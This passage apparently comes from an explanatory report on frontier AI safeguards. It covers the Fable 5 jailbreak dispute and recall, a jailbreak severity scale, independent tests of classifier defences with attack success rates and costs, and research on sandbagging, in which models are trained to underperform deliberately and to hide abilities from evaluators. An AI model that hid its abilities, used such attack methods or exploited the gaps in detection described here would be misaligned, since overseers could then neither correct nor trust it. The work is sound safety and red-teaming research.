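Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thought the technique fell well short of that. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he distinguished a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw is exploitable, from a complete automated attack, which only the Mythos models could build. He said that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel and ask for all its security bugs, and that Amazon was not claiming to have done so. This is reassuring, but a recorded failed attempt would be better evidence than the lack of a claim from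 Amazon after a few days of testing.

### The administration's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's account in a post on X on June 13, which Zvi quotes point by point. "Fable is Mythos with guardrails," Sacks wrote, and if the guardrails fail, people who should not have Mythos's cyber abilities get them. He said Anthropic itself had promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon and had asked for regulation. According to Sacks, when a trusted partner found a jailbreak, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks added that the administration had acted reluctantly and would lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the fault.

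The argument has force because the harm from a failed safeguard depends on what the model behind it can do. Axios reported at the launch that Mythos, in recent testing, had needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. The same gap in GPT-5.5's safeguards would have mattered less because GPT-5.5 was less capable. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models therefore doesn't fully answer Sacks. An administration official similarly told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

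Officials also had some reason to suspect larger gaps. Zvi points out that, according to Fable 5's model card, Britain's AI Security Institute had demonstrated a substantial jailbreak. The institute had said it was making progress towards a universal one. A day after Jassy's call, the government could hardly have established how far Amazon's technique extended.

Sacks's argument is weaker on what counts as a failure. He wrote that Anthropic had a responsibility to patch any vulnerability, "big or small", and he could not see how a jailbreak that let people operate a cyberweapon might not be serious. No public evidence shows that this jailbreak let people do that. Classifiers with a wide safety margin can let through a probably harmless request and still block the dangerous ones, so one gap does not mean the whole guard has failed.

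The directive was also a poor fit for the problem. It sorted users by nationality, although the bypass would have worked just as well for an American, and it covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users did not need a bypass.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic objected that "the finding of a narrow potential jailbreak" was no reason to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It repeated its warning from Fable 5's release that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. If one were enough for a recall, no company could release a new frontier model. On this view, regulators should judge a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can already get, and this one added nothing.

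A recall also takes the model away from defenders. By June 14, more than 40 security leaders, including Stamos and Moussouris, had signed an open letter calling on the administration to reverse the restrictions. They argued that anyone could reproduce the reported capability with GPT-5.5, other Claude models or Kimi. According to CyberScoop, they also wrote that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

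That last claim supports the case against the shutdown, but it conflicts with Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 is better at this work than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If the letter is right, Fable 5 hardly needed such strict safeguards.

Anthropic was also judging its own product, and its critics say it dismissed the report too quickly. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic initially took the position that "this is not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter.

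Both accounts could be partly true, because it is unclear what the government asked for. Zvi noted that Anthropic could block one technique quickly but could not promise that nobody would ever find another. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials insisted on guardrails that users could not bypass, which no developer could honestly have promised.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had the expertise to judge the report, but according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it was only peripherally involved in the decision. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) argues that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a private company's model. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process, set out in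 law and based on technical facts. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

### The repair and its cost

Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington for talks that weekend, but the talks had reached an impasse by June 16. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after the order.

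In a letter reported by the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. By then the government had also begun to intervene at OpenAI, which said on June 26 that, at the government's request, it was first offering GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners.

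To close the gap, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that still get through may contain information but not enough detail to help an attacker. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts approved of safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate. But their view is public only through Anthropic's account. Officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier that month to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

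The 99% figure applies to one known technique, and attackers can retry and adapt. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which passes one half at 69 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic's monitoring is there to notice someone who keeps trying. The figure also gives no indication of how the classifier would handle a new technique, though Fable 5's safeguards did hold in outside tests that July, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

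Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish how much more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days users were complaining that the model had become worse at coding and would not answer basic biology questions.

The only estimate of the overall performance loss is a poor one. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* repeats a figure from the website Geeky Gadgets, which put the returned model roughly 10 points below the June version on benchmarks. The loss was greatest on observability tasks, which involve tracking how running software behaves. Even if the figure is right, Fable 5 itself may not have become less capable, because scores would also drop if the classifiers sent more of the test questions to Opus 4.8.

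The false-alarm problem seems to have been partly temporary. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it chose a wide safety margin because the new model was better at cyber tasks. Even so, it reported fewer false alarms than with Fable 5 at launch, though more than with Opus 5. It had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for the new model.

### Scoring the bypass

After the shutdown, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the results. They may then raise the level, for instance if the developer cannot fix the gap quickly, but may not lower it.

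Applied to the Amazon bypass, the criteria give roughly this result:

| Criterion | What it measures | The Amazon bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero, because weaker public models did the same |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | Above zero for finding flaws, since it found several; zero for the exploit, since there was only one |
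| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Probably low |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Near zero while confidential, higher after the publicity |

Under the draft's rules, a capability gain of zero ends the scoring, so the bypass is CJS-0 regardless of the other three rows. The evidence for those rows is mixed. Moussouris described a laborious process, which suggests a low score for ease, but Axios reports that Anthropic's officials had told the administration the jailbreak was relatively simple. The technique also became easier to discover on June 12, when Anthropic outlined it in a public statement.

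Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. Today the same result would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks need an urgent response, but it makes the score depend on other companies' products. As freely available models improve, the same bypass gets a lower severity score, even if attackers as a group are becoming more dangerous. A long run of zeros could therefore mean only that one developer is adding little to a danger that may still be large.

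The scale's rule about zero gain also favors Anthropic's side of the June dispute, because the score is based only on what testers have already obtained. Sacks was worried about what else might get past the guard. An official who shared his worry could reasonably ask testers to try the technique on much harder targets before accepting a zero.

The scale does not cover prompt leaks. Anthropic says that getting Claude to reveal its system prompt is not a cybersecurity risk and that it does not intend to prevent this, so the leak of Fable 5's prompt that same week would not be rated.

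### From the draft to an industry scale

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades a jailbreak by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match three of the criteria in Anthropic's draft.

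Ferreira compares it to CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10 and help decide which to fix first. The comparison is imperfect because a jailbreak's capability gain falls when a rival model can do the same thing, while a flaw's basic CVSS score stays the same even if a rival product has the same flaw. A shared scale would have given Anthropic and the administration common terms in June, but they would still have had to agree on what to compare Fable 5 with and how much testing was enough.

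When Anthropic proposed its draft in June, it hoped that the scale and its work with the government would lead to regulation that applied equally to every frontier developer, unlike the June directive, which had applied to only one.

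## What deployed safeguards withstand in independent tests

The argument over Fable 5 centered on a single bypass that one team found within days of the launch. Larger tests measure how often many attacks succeed against the same safeguards, so they better show how much an attacker limited to text can recover. By 2026 the results varied widely. Breaking one leading model's safeguards cost about $58, while none of 1,500 attacks on two others succeeded reliably enough to count.

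### Classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for building safety classifiers from a "constitution", a plain-language list of content to allow and content to block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes many questions and answers of both kinds, and software then translates them, paraphrases them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers train the classifiers on the results, along with harmless material from contractors. If a new danger emerges, they can edit the list and repeat the process.

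One classifier checks the user's input. Another checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each token how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the estimate is too high, the answer stops. An output classifier can therefore stop an answer halfway through, whereas the refusals that Qi and colleagues studied depended mostly on the first few tokens.

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, though that figure could be off by a third or more. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required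 about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five.

Even these partial successes probably overstate what the attackers achieved. In many of the best reports, attackers exploited the grading by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by getting very long answers that scored points through their length. But the prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude.

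An improved version reduced the model's usefulness much less. In a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, 86% worked on Claude without classifiers and 4.4% worked with them, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which could be chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry.

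Unlike those jailbreaks, human attackers could adapt to the classifiers. For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal.

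The participants had help that a real attacker would lack. An automatic grader told them when an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so nobody lost a working attack to an update. These advantages probably helped the participants find a real weakness sooner.

### A cheaper successor

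Anthropic's further testing found two kinds of attack that got past the pair of classifiers. One splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. The other gets the model to answer in disguised terms that look harmless to a classifier that reads only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore used a single classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation before it.

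This was more robust but took 50% more computing to run. To reduce that, the researchers' final system first screens traffic with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity as it writes. The probe adds almost no computing because the model has already done most of the necessary work. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

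Paid attackers tried four versions, again with eight forbidden questions about weapons. An attack counts here as a serious break if it got answers to at least six questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Relative computing cost | Attempts | Serious breaks | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
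| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

About 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system produced one serious break and no universal jailbreak. The system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier in the second row.

The saving is clear, but there is only weak evidence that the final system is also the most robust. At the first system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between some of the contests.

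Contests can also miss attacks. No paid participant found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside the contest did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

A successful attack can also make the model's answers worse. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% under one attack of the kind that beat the older classifiers and 49% under another. These attacks would have made the model comply but left it much less capable. Cunningham and colleagues warn against relying on this effect, since the difference between the two attacks' scores suggests that other attacks could reduce capability less.

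### What it cost to break four models

Anthropic ran all these tests on its own safeguards. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, tried the same attacks on models from four companies (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The group started with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker put together another 500.

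The test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If an attack worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72 in the domain. An attack counted as universal in a domain if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

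| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks worked broadly on Grok 4.5. Yet all four models refused nearly all the chemical and explosives requests made without a jailbreak. Grok and Gemini had evidently learned to refuse, but common attacks got past the refusals.

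The counts of successful attacks on the weaker models are probably too low. Automated graders scored the attacks, and in a check against human judgments they missed 23.6% of successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes.

A developer's safeguards can also be much stronger in one domain than another. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

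The $58 and $278 figures are what the random search cost divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, and many of the finds were variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for someone who tries attacks one at a time and stops at the first that works:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts spent on each attack

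The attacker saves money by testing each attack briefly and dropping the ones that look weak. With this test, breaking Grok 4.5 outside biology costs $102 to $206, depending on the domain, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $307 to $581. Without it, breaking Gemini in the cyber domain costs about $6,200. FAR.AI's claim that both models broke for under $300 therefore depends on using the average.

All these estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. As *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges, they measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for one. They are more useful for ranking models than for estimating a criminal's budget.

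### What "held" means

The $14,000 figure was not a spending limit at which FAR.AI gave up. It is a statistical lower bound. If a share *p* of the possible attacks work, the chance that *n* random ones all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 failures, *p* is therefore probably below 0.3%, and an attacker drawing from the same pool would on average have to try more than 300 attacks to find one that works. Timm and colleagues turn a bound of this kind into dollars. They give the same figure, $14,200, for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, so it says more about the size of the test than about how strong Fable 5 is.

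The bound also applies only to attacks like those FAR.AI tried, which were all fixed in advance. The test left out methods that keep changing a prompt in response to the model's answers, because running them on every request would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, someone has found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. This is consistent with FAR.AI's result, since a model that withstands 1,500 fixed attacks can still fail against another.

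Models that "held" may still have given some harmful answers, since an attack that worked on half of a domain's requests would not have counted as universal. Anthropic and FAR.AI also set different thresholds for a universal jailbreak. The one serious break in Anthropic's final system covered at least six of eight questions (75%). Anthropic did not call it universal because it fell short of all eight, but on breadth alone it would have met FAR.AI's standard.

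FAR.AI also did not check whether the answers it obtained were accurate. Timm and colleagues argue that this matters less than it used to, citing recent research in which jailbreaks stopped degrading answers as models became more capable. Checking accuracy probably would not change the models' ranking, since one had hundreds of universal jailbreaks and another had none. But the test measured only how readily the models agreed to help, not how useful that help was.

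The two strongest results are still real progress. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that FAR.AI found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 that year and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce them. Timm and colleagues credit the later results to more than a year of work on layered defences. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk, a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute similarly attributed the gains to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. The researcher's team had nevertheless jailbroken every model it had tested.

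### Refusals by the model and blocks from outside

Users may not be able to tell whether a model declined their request or a separate system blocked it. Sharma and colleagues measured the effects of refusal training and separate classifiers by replaying a sample of prompts from their first contest. A version of Claude with no refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Refusal training lowered this only to 14%. Adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%.

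The starting figure is low because many contestants had reworded their questions to look innocent. The sample also makes refusal training look worse than it is, since people trying to beat a guarded model tend to use prompts that already get past ordinary refusals. Refusal training works much better against plain requests, as FAR.AI's test showed, and the classifiers matter most when an attacker has some skill.

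*Toward a safer future*, published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis on December 1, 2026, introduced a Safety Index built from five sets of tests. One set applies common jailbreak techniques to harmful requests. The score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, giving more weight to refusals. If only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would score highest. Anthropic's 2025 prototype, which had a 44% refusal rate, illustrates the problem with that standard.

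Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, which may run safeguards outside the model, and tests open-weight models locally without classifiers. This reasonably reflects what a determined attacker faces, because someone who downloads a model to misuse it does not have to install a filter. However, the index does not compare refusal training alone. An open-weight model could be better trained to refuse than a closed rival and still score lower because the rival has a good classifier. A business that runs the open model behind its own filter would be better protected than the score suggests.

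Safeguards outside the model are also easier to repair. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could add a classifier for all users at once. *Security Stress Test* notes that the developer of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro cannot patch copies people have already downloaded.

### What a 1.4% break rate means

FAR.AI's cost figures are for attacks that work repeatedly, whereas Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures how often a single attempt succeeds. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts that rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% on requests for help with chemical weapons and 2.9% on requests for help with biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates are 5.7% and 6.2%. Both models came out in November 2026, so these results are more current than FAR.AI's.

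Even at a success rate of 1.4% per attempt, an attacker who keeps trying may eventually succeed. If attempts were independent, as in the earlier calculation for Anthropic's new classifier, 50 attempts at chemical misuse would have about a 51% chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% against Gemini 4 Neon.

Real attempts are not independent, and assuming they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose that 14 out of 1,000 attacks always work on a model and the other 986 never do. The average success rate is 1.4%. Someone who picks one of the 1,000 at random and repeats it 50 times has a 1.4% chance of success, while someone who tries 50 different attacks has about a 51% chance. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better, and anyone who starts with a known working attack needs only one attempt.

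Gray Swan's contest in November 2026 suggests that attackers differ greatly in how often they succeed. The 4,508 participants sent about 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% broke a model, but only 1,179 people had any success. If every message had a 2.8% chance of breaking a model, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, and the average participant sent more than 1,200. Many of those who failed probably gave up early, but differences in skill and in the models they attacked must also have mattered. The people who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each, so they probably reused whatever worked.

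The choice of model mattered too. Break rates in the contest ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Contestants can send thousands of hostile messages without penalty, but on a commercial service each blocked message can count against the sender. If a company closed an account after ten attempts, an attacker would have, by the same calculation, a 13% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra before the ban and a 44% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. Opening another account would take time and money, and the company could check the new account for the same pattern of requests. After its 2025 public test, Anthropic proposed investigating users who repeatedly set off its classifiers and updating the classifiers if it found a weakness.

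Monitoring works better when the other safeguards are strong. At a 1.4% success rate, an attacker fails about 70 times on average before the first success, which gives the company many chances to notice. At 5.7%, the average is about 17 failures. But monitoring does little against someone who has already developed a working attack on another model. It also doesn't cover people who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

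### A fix for one wording

To make a weapon that takes many steps, an attacker needs a jailbreak that keeps working, while a single abusive image requires only one success.

In June 2026 Mindgard, a British AI security company, found a prompt that got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and graphically violent images. In a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, OpenAI said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Mindgard said that slightly reworded versions still got through, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). The following month, Mindgard told Axios that the jailbreak also worked on Grok (*Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026).

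OpenAI's fix in this case did not cover close variants of the prompt and could not protect another company's product, which shows the limits of patching one prompt at a time. A failure rate can't be calculated from this case because nobody has published how many similar prompts OpenAI's safeguards stopped.

Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test. The test covered requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks, which FAR.AI chose partly because developers have put the most effort into guarding against them. Timm and colleagues expected safeguards in other areas to be weaker.

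## Experiments with abilities hidden by training

FAR.AI did not check how good the models' answers were. Even a careful check would have lacked a baseline, since outsiders rarely know what a model can do with its safeguards off. Some researchers get a baseline by hiding an ability themselves. They train a model to do badly at something it does well, then measure how much of the lost score each method restores.

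Most of these experiments are concerned with safety tests more than with attackers. Developers decide how heavily to guard a model partly by testing what it can do, and a model that did badly on purpose would look safer than it is. Researchers call this "sandbagging" and use "elicitation" for attempts to bring out a model's best performance. The results are also relevant to attackers, because an evaluator who only writes prompts has the same means as an attacker limited to text, while one who fine-tunes the model has the same means as someone who has downloaded its weights.

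### How a password lock works

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced the kind of model that most of this research uses. A password-locked model performs well only when a set phrase is in the prompt, and otherwise about as badly as a much weaker model. To make one, the researchers collected good answers to a set of problems from a strong model and poor answers from a weak one. They then trained the strong model on both:

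training set = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer to x)}

Here x stands for a problem. Most of the examples without the password had another phrase in its place, so that the model would respond only to the password.

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *possesses* an ability if some reasonable prompt would get it to perform well. A prompt that asks for a professional translator's work is reasonable. One that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because it supplies part of the ability. A locked model therefore possesses its hidden ability by definition, and anyone who knows the password can recover it with text alone. The experiments measure what people can recover without knowing it. Later papers usually report this as a share of the gap:

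recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

### What a few demonstrations recovered

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and answering questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without the password.

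On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU took a few hundred, probably because its one-letter answers give a model much less information than a full worked solution. The researchers had hidden the ability themselves, so they knew the training was restoring it. For the six updates that undid Llama's refusals, this was only an inference.

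The MMLU task also allows a direct comparison between showing a model correct answers in its prompt and training it on them. Every MMLU prompt contained one question with its correct answer, which normally makes a model more likely to answer correctly too, but the locked model had learned to do badly anyway. Training on correct answers did unlock the model.

Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also restored performance on the others, and this mostly held even when each branch had its own password. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their hidden level. An evaluator who suspects a model of hiding an ability that exceeds any human's would have no good demonstrations to give it.

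Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens those that score well. This recovered most of the performance on programming and fault-finding. It worked less well on mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so poor at mathematics that the locked model made hardly any correct attempts to strengthen.

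### Harder locks in *The Elicitation Game*

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods on two kinds of trained lock. The first was an ordinary password lock, and the second added circuit breaking, further training that pushes the model's internal activity away from its normal patterns whenever the password is missing. The tasks were writing code and answering multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks.

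According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities in these experiments, but only fine-tuning worked on code. Steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity as it runs, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

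Le and colleagues then measured recovery on eleven password-locked models of their own, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice science questions, the locks had lowered accuracy by 77 to 98 percentage points. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the lost accuracy (above 100%, the model did slightly better than it had with the password). A more precise form of steering, which sets one internal quantity to the value it takes when the password is present, did about as well, but it needs a few examples of the model behaving honestly. On WMDP questions, a version of this method that never used the password recovered only about 28%.

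Locks made by circuit breaking were much harder to open. On one that Le and colleagues built, no method, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19%, although accuracy with the password stayed within four points of the original model's. They also tried a "soft prompt", a set of numbers that a computer optimises directly and that can take values no typed text could. It recovered at most 2%. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) found a similar divide in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*. Editing one layer of the model opened 28 of 33 simpler locks and none of the 15 circuit-broken ones.

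These models are also hard to score. Le and colleagues steered a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues, and seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they scored only the model's choice of letter. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the actual recovery was 35%.

### The auditing game

In those studies the researchers knew which models were locked. Britain's AI Security Institute tested what happens when they don't know. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging, and on which tests.

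The red team had trained two of the models, both built from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, to hide their abilities by imitating the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar did this on almost everything unless it received a password, while Oak did it only on hacking exercises. The three honest models included decoys with odd habits, such as piling up double negatives or switching languages. They also included Yew, which was the small Llama padded with layers that did nothing, so that it looked like a bigger model.

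The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and judged only Cedar fit for release. The team suspected Yew mostly because Yew performed worse than the team expected for a model of its apparent size.

Prompting caused many of these mistakes. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, some deliberately irrelevant, such as Bible verses. Cedar gained less from them than Yew did. One approach raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 8 points, more than half of the 13 points its password restored. That was the team's only success with prompting, though the honest models sometimes gained as much and some of the rise may have been luck.

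Linear probes trained to detect signs of deception in the models' internal activity pointed to Cedar, but the team didn't trust the probes because they also reacted to double negatives.

The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct answer to a test raised its score on that test above the level it reached with the password, and the team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team had no time to train Oak on a hacking exercise, and training it on other tasks did not change its result on the hacking test. The team therefore lowered its suspicion of Oak from 93% to 49%, judged it incorrectly, and finished with a score of two out of five.

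Taylor and colleagues later ran the missing experiment. Fine-tuning on one demonstration raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, far more than the 13 points the password restored. Training had evidently added or improved something beyond what the lock was hiding, so a large gain after fine-tuning does not show how much a model was holding back. One of the honest models also gained 10 points on science questions. Training was therefore a good way to remove sandbagging but a less reliable way to detect it.

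The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals dropped almost to zero, but neither Cedar nor Oak got any better at the tests. Earlier researchers had restored some hidden abilities this way, perhaps because their training examples were closer to the test questions. In Cedar and Oak, at least, the restriction on willingness to answer was separate from the restriction on answer quality.

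Five models and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate. In an easier practice round, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and accused no honest model. The red team had made one of those sandbaggers by instructing a model to underperform and training on the results, which left some obviously deliberate mistakes, whereas Cedar had learned to make the mistakes a weaker model makes.

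### Locks that resist reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning had recovered most of the hidden abilities in the 2024 experiments. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) hid some that it could not recover. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B to write subtly faulty code whenever the task contained a sign that it came from a safety evaluation. The model passed about 20% of the tests with that sign and about 65% without it.

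Reinforcement learning depends on the model sometimes doing well. The version Jang and colleagues used compares each attempt with the average of a group, so if every attempt fails equally, there is no better attempt to reinforce. A model with a light lock reached two to three times its initial score on the hidden task. When longer training had made the lock strong, the score barely changed.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on correct answers instead of relying on it to generate them, fully restored the hidden ability in both models. Using good solutions from a smaller Qwen model, this took about 80 steps for the lightly locked model and about 100 for the strongly locked one. Jang and colleagues call this a sanity check, because an evaluator facing a real case might not have such solutions.

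They also tried creating the lock with only a prompt, which told an otherwise unchanged model to underperform. On one coding test, reinforcement learning restored the model's normal performance within 100 steps, while a trained lock held for more than 500. Adding examples of subtle failure to the prompt strengthened the lock on that test but not on another, and no prompted lock was as strong as the trained one.

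Detection went better than in the auditing game. A second model could usually tell the locked coding models from honest but weaker ones by reading their code and the short justifications that came with it. Cedar had learned to copy a weaker model's mistakes, but the locked models had learned to plan their failures, which may have made them easier to spot.

### When a prompt is enough

The results vary with how the researchers hid the ability:

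| How the ability was hidden | What text recovered | What training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | All of it, once the instruction is changed | Most or all, by reinforcement learning (Jang and colleagues) |
| Password lock, multiple choice | Some success in *The Elicitation Game* | 90–103% of the gap (Le and colleagues) |
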